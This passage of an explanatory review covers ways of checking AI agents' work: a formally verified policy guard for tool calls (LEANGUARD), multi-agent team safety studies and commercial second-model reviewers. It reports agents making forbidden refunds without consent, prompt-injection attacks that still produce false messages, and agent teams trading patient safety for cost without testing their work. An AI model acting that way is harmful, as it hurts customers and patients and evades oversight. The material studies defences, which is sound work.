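The main proof shows that LEANGUARD applies a policy exactly as the policy's logical definition requires. Whenever LEANGUARD admits a call, the evidence it used satisfies the policy. If that evidence is accurate and every call with consequences passes through LEANGUARD, the agent can't take an action that the written policy denies.

The proof doesn't show that the written policy is correct. For τ²-bench, a language model helped draft the rules from the English text, and people corrected them by hand. If they had left out a shop's rule on payment methods, LEANGUARD would allow the gift-card refund and the proof would still hold. Two of the τ²-bench rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped broke only those two rules.

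False evidence is as big a problem. In the experiments, a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen by reading the conversation and deciding whether the customer had agreed. It made some mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's limit on a payment. Even a real confirmation may not prevent the $65 refund, since a customer who is owed $25 might confirm it.

### Results with models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

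The LEANGUARD experiments test small models directly, which GuardianAgentBench does not. Five Qwen models attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Enforcing the policies took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean.

| Model | Success without a guard | With LEANGUARD, bare denial | With LEANGUARD, feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
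| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All five | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the recordings can't show whether the customer had consented. With LEANGUARD, the agents made no such calls, which follows from its design, and it stopped 338 changes that lacked the customer's confirmation.

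Denials without feedback lowered overall success by 3.8 points, which was statistically significant. Denials with feedback lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The loss with feedback was larger in retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. When Sankar and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter model four times on the official test tasks, its retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One of the two overly strict rules may explain part of the loss, since it allows only one modification per order and stopped 158 retail calls.

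Feedback also helped agents recover from denials. After a bare denial, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 cases (5.5%). When the denial came with feedback, they did so in 48 of 526 cases (9.1%). Both rates are low partly because many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead.

Changing the arguments could have fixed 252 of the 1,613 policy denials. The automatic search found a permitted edit for 88 of these, usually in about two milliseconds, and 64 of the edits sent a refund to the original payment method. No agent received the edits, so it's unclear how many tasks they would have saved. An edit can also satisfy the policy without being what the customer wanted.

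Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD's resistance to attacks on DTap, a security benchmark. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. However, this setup allowed agents to read records but not change them, so a shop's agent, for example, couldn't issue any refunds. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

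The results in telecoms are more informative, because the legitimate tasks there rarely require changes. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Across all domains, 289 attacks still succeeded, but LEANGUARD allowed no changes to records in any of them. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a misstated bill. LEANGUARD doesn't check messages, so it wouldn't stop an agent from telling a customer about a refund that doesn't exist.

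### Who checks the finished work

A system can fail as a whole even when each part passes its checks, especially when several agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

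The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. Teams tended to sacrifice safety for cost more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's score was about 59 points lower than the single agent's. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, and teams again scored lower on safety.

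No form of review that Srinivasan and colleagues tested consistently brought the teams of agents back to the level of a single agent. They tried a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that emphasised the safety of the whole system.

Other changes worked better. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points, across five models:

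| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Naming a lead helped greatly with the sepsis program but made almost no difference to the recommender. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement.

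The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap between teams and single agents. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender, where the effect wasn't significant. The figures don't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the behaviours weren't randomly assigned.

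The sepsis result suggests that a shop that splits refunds among several agents might benefit from making one agent responsible for comparing the final amount with the complaint, and letting it correct the amount. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only five large Claude models. The gap on the sepsis task was also only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1, so the 59-point gap for Mythos Preview is a poor guide to how a team of 8-billion-parameter models would behave.

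## Evidence from commercial systems that use a second model

Several companies now sell products in which one model checks another's work, and some have published test results. In all the tests with detailed figures, the model being checked was a large commercial one, so the results provide little direct evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model on a home computer.

### How Leni checks a spreadsheet

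The most detailed report concerns Leni, an AI business analyst for office work in finance and property. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) breaks down Leni's scores to estimate what each part of the system contributes. Dastidar founded and runs the company that makes Leni, so the company was testing its own product, although the study reports its weaknesses in unusual detail.

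The main test was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 tasks in which a system edits a workbook. The system fails a task if any cell in the answer area is wrong.

Suppose the shop wants its total refunds for May. Leni's generator, Claude Opus 4.6, writes code that puts a SUM formula in a cell. The code library that saves the workbook doesn't calculate formulas, so Claude never receives the total. If a refund is stored as text instead of a number, SUM skips it and the total is too low.

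Leni therefore opens the saved workbook in LibreOffice, a free office program, which calculates every formula. Leni-Cell-S, a model with about 4 billion parameters, then compares the calculated values with the user's instructions. If it flags a problem, Claude tries to fix it and the small model checks the workbook again. The loop runs at most twice.

### Where the 11 points came from

| Setup | Correct tasks out of 400 | Score |
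|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 321 | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompts and scaffolding | 359 | 89.75% |
| With recalculation and the small verifier | 365 | 91.25% |

Scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model, accounts for 9.5 of the 11 points. The verification step added the other 1.5 points because six tasks passed that would otherwise have failed. Claude already checked its own work in the middle setup, so the 1.5 points measure the gain from adding an outside check to self-checking.

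The 9.5 points are less certain because Dastidar took the score for Claude alone from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the model ran with a three-line prompt, and didn't rerun the model under Leni's conditions. As with Forge, a minimal baseline makes the rest of the system look more valuable.

Dastidar attributes most of Leni's overall gain to scaffolding, routing and specialist models. Routing, which sends each step to a suitable model, was used in a different test, GAIA. Planning raised the GAIA score from about 60% to 70%, routing raised it to about 74%, and the complete system scored 75.2%. All of these figures except 75.2% are internal estimates, so the final increase of about one point is too uncertain to attribute to verification.

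Leni had earlier published a GAIA score of 77.6%. Dastidar regraded the stored runs and found that the figure for the easiest tasks had counted the best of three attempts. The corrected score of 75.2% counts one attempt per task.

### What the small verifier caught

The verification loop ran on 397 of the 400 spreadsheet tasks:

| | Workbook was wrong | Workbook was right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
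| Verifier flagged it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Verifier passed it | 32 | 357 | 389 |
| Total | 40 | 357 | 397 |

The catch rate was 8 of 40, or 20%, and Claude fixed 6 of those 8, or 75%. The verifier raised no false alarms, so the part of the accuracy-after-review formula that covers damage to correct answers drops out:

gain = share of wrong answers × catch rate × fix rate = 0.101 × 0.20 × 0.75 ≈ 0.015

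The result necessarily matches the 1.5 points measured on this benchmark, because all three rates come from the same run and multiplying them gives back the six repaired tasks. A test of the formula would estimate the rates on one set of tasks and use them to predict the gain on another.

The figures are more useful for deciding what to improve. If Claude had fixed every flagged error, Leni would have gained only two more tasks, or 0.5 points. Dastidar estimates that catching every error could add as many as 8 points if Claude fixed them all. If it fixed 75%, the gain would be 6 points. The gain could be even smaller if some of the 32 missed errors came from misreading the instructions, since Claude might misread them again during the repair. Dastidar hasn't yet sorted those errors by cause.

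In 26 tasks, Claude changed the workbook in the first round and went on to a second, but the verifier flagged only 8 workbooks. The study doesn't explain what prompted the other changes, so the loop's full effect may differ from the six rescues.

### Replacing the small verifier with the large generator

In a separate run, Leni gave the checking job to Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that had written the workbooks. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar's explanation is that the generator tends to rationalise cells it has just written instead of flagging them.

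A second test gave a similar result. BullshitBench consists of 100 professional-sounding questions that rest on invented ideas, and the correct response is to reject the premise. When Leni replaced another small, trained checker with the large model, correct rejections fell by 4 to 5 percentage points.

Dastidar concludes that a checker needs to be independent of the generator and specialised for the task. These runs don't separate the effects of the two, because Leni had trained its small models specifically for checking. Testing a large model from another developer, without that training, would have helped to separate them, but Leni didn't do this. Leni-Cell-S also isn't entirely independent. Leni started from an open Qwen model and trained it partly on explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6.

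The difference of four rescues could also be chance, since each count comes from a single run. Two full runs of the same spreadsheet system differed on 11 tasks, although server failures probably caused most of those differences. Still, the result suggests that a small model trained for one narrow check can usefully review a much larger model's work.

### How Rubber Duck works

GitHub launched Rubber Duck in April 2026 as an experimental feature of Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. At launch, a Claude model wrote the code and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it.

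Copilot can request a review after drafting a plan, after writing complicated code, or after writing tests but before running them. It can also request one when it gets stuck, and the user can request one at any time. Copilot usually skips the review for small changes.

The reviewer can read the project's files but can't edit them, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. It returns a list of problems, ranked by severity, with a suggested fix for each. The generator then decides how to respond, much as in the read-only workflow from UT Austin.

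GitHub gives three examples of errors Rubber Duck caught. In one, a proposed scheduler would have started and immediately stopped without running any jobs. In another, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which removed three of four categories from every search without producing an error message. The examples don't show whether a fresh Claude session would also have missed these errors.

### What it means to close 74.7% of a gap

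GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems from real open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The calculation is:

share of gap closed = (reviewed Sonnet − Sonnet alone) ÷ (Opus alone − Sonnet alone)

GitHub didn't publish the three scores, so the size of the improvement in points is unknown. Closing 74.7% of the gap would be a gain of about 1.5 points if Opus leads Sonnet by 2 points, or about 15 points if it leads by 20.

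When the gap is small, the percentage of it that review closes is also very sensitive to chance. Suppose Sonnet scores 50%, Sonnet with review 53% and Opus 54%. Review has closed 75% of the gap. If Opus scored 53% on another run, the figure would be 100%, and if it scored 56%, the figure would be 50%, even though review added 3 points each time.

Sonnet with a reviewer scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If Sonnet alone solved 40% of the problems, a relative increase of 3.8% would be only 1.5 percentage points.

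GitHub identified the hardest problems across three trials. If it chose problems that Sonnet had failed and also took Sonnet's baseline score from those trials, the selection would include some problems on which Sonnet was merely unlucky. Sonnet would then tend to do better on a new attempt even without a reviewer.

GitHub attributes the benefit to using a different model family, but it reported no test with a Claude reviewer. It also didn't report how GPT-5.4 performed alone. If GPT-5.4 solves more of these problems than Sonnet, a developer might get better results by using it to write the code. As in Song's experiment, the benefit could come mainly from adding a strong reviewer.

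In May 2026, GitHub added Claude as a reviewer for GPT's work and made the newer GPT-5.5 available to review Claude's. GitHub (2026) moved Rubber Duck out of its experimental stage in June. Neither announcement included new test scores.

### Critique and Council

In March 2026, Microsoft added a second model to Researcher, its tool for writing long reports from web pages and company documents. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes two arrangements, called Critique and Council.

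In Critique, one model writes a report and another improves it. According to Microsoft's user instructions, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request and whether every key claim has a citation. It then revises the report itself, whereas Rubber Duck only returns comments.

In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report on the same question. A third model call summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. The user can read both reports, so disagreements stay visible instead of being settled by a vote. Microsoft's announcement included no test scores for Council.

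### The seven-point lead on DRACO

Microsoft tested Critique on the benchmark in *DRACO* (2026), which consists of 100 research tasks adapted from real requests to the AI search company Perplexity. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 39 criteria. A language model decides whether a report meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = points for the criteria the report meets ÷ total positive points available

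Some criteria describe faults, such as dangerous medical advice, and carry negative points.

Microsoft's Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (standard error 1.9) higher than the best system in the original paper, Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6. The Perplexity system scored 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so Microsoft's score was about 57.4%.

Microsoft took its rivals' scores from the February 2026 paper and didn't run their systems again. Its lead could therefore come from better search tools, different prompts or a better main model, as well as from the review. Such differences can have a large effect on scores. With the same judge, Perplexity's system scored 7.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and code tools, even though it used the same model.

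The way Perplexity built the benchmark may also have lowered the company's own score. Perplexity started from requests that had led to complaints or negative ratings from users. Whenever its system scored above 90% on a task, the experts revised the task or its marking scheme.

The choice of judge can change the gap between two systems by more than the reported lead. The DRACO researchers graded the same reports with three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.4 points below OpenAI's o3 research system when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but 9.3 points above it when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the two scored almost the same. Steel.dev, which publishes a DRACO leaderboard, also warns that the judge has the greatest influence on the scores.

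Microsoft chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was the strictest of the three, but a strict judge can still be biased towards certain kinds of writing. A second judge would have helped check for this bias.

### Researcher with and without Critique

Microsoft also compared Researcher with and without Critique, using the same judge. This comparison is much better evidence about the review step than the lead over Perplexity is.

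| Part of the score | Gain from Critique |
|---|---:|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 points |
| Presentation | 3.04 points |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 points |

Citation quality also improved, though by less than breadth and depth. All these gains were statistically significant. The improvement was significant in eight of the ten subject areas, all except academic questions and searches for hard-to-find facts.

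Since no part of the score rose by more than 3.33 points, Critique probably accounts for about 3 points of the 7-point lead. Researcher without a second model probably already beat Perplexity's February score. Yet Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* presents the DRACO result as a win for Critique over "single-model approaches".

Only part of the gain reflects fewer errors. A reviewer can raise the breadth score by adding a missing topic, or the presentation score by reorganising the text, without correcting any false statement. The 2.58-point gain in factual accuracy is the closest measure of error reduction, but it can also come from adding correct facts that the draft left out.

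The comparison also doesn't show that the reviewer has to be a different model. To show that, Microsoft would need to test GPT revising its own draft in a new session and Claude writing the whole report alone. It published neither result, so some or all of the gain may come from giving the report a second pass.

### Costs, delays and complaints

Company reports are good evidence that a design is practical. Leni's loop ran on almost every spreadsheet task using an ordinary office program, and Rubber Duck went from experiment to general release in about two months. Companies also know what their systems cost and how customers use them, which most academic researchers don't.

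However, a company also chooses the benchmark, the baseline and which results to publish. None of the three published a budget-matched control. Dastidar acknowledges that Leni hasn't compared its loop with taking the best of several attempts on the same token budget. The main results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often a second model prevented a mistake in a customer's work.

Information on cost and delay is sparse. Dastidar estimates that a call to the small spreadsheet verifier costs about a tenth as much as the same call to a leading large model, but hasn't published how much time the loop adds. GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that Rubber Duck adds some delay and uses an additional model. It argues that catching mistakes early can save time and computation overall, but gives no figures.

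In a GitHub discussion, one user asked whether the reviews would use up their allowance of premium requests. Another reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended up with more than ten Rubber Duck agents. That may have been a rare fault, but it shows why developers should limit how often an agent can request a review.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't cover how Critique affects token use, but the DRACO results suggest a possible range. Perplexity's best system read about 779,000 tokens per task and wrote about 8,800. A reviewer that read only the finished report would add little to that total, while one that reopened every source could nearly double it.

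### Small reviewers and small generators

The newest commercial claim is more relevant to small models. In December 2026, Pogorelec reported in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that the most thorough tier of GitHub's code-review service now uses eight AI agents and combines their findings. This service, which is separate from Rubber Duck, reviews code before it becomes part of a project.

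In a post explaining the design, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, GitHub says it found that several smaller reviewers using complementary models often did better than one reviewer using a stronger model for the same price. However, the smaller models may still be far too large for a single graphics card.

Leni provides the clearest evidence about a reviewer small enough to run locally, but its small model only looked for errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and repaired the workbooks. If a small generator got half its tasks wrong and the catch and fix rates stayed the same, the gain would be 7.5 points instead of 1.5. But a small generator may fix far fewer than 75% of the errors it is told about, so a developer would need to measure that rate before expecting a similar gain.
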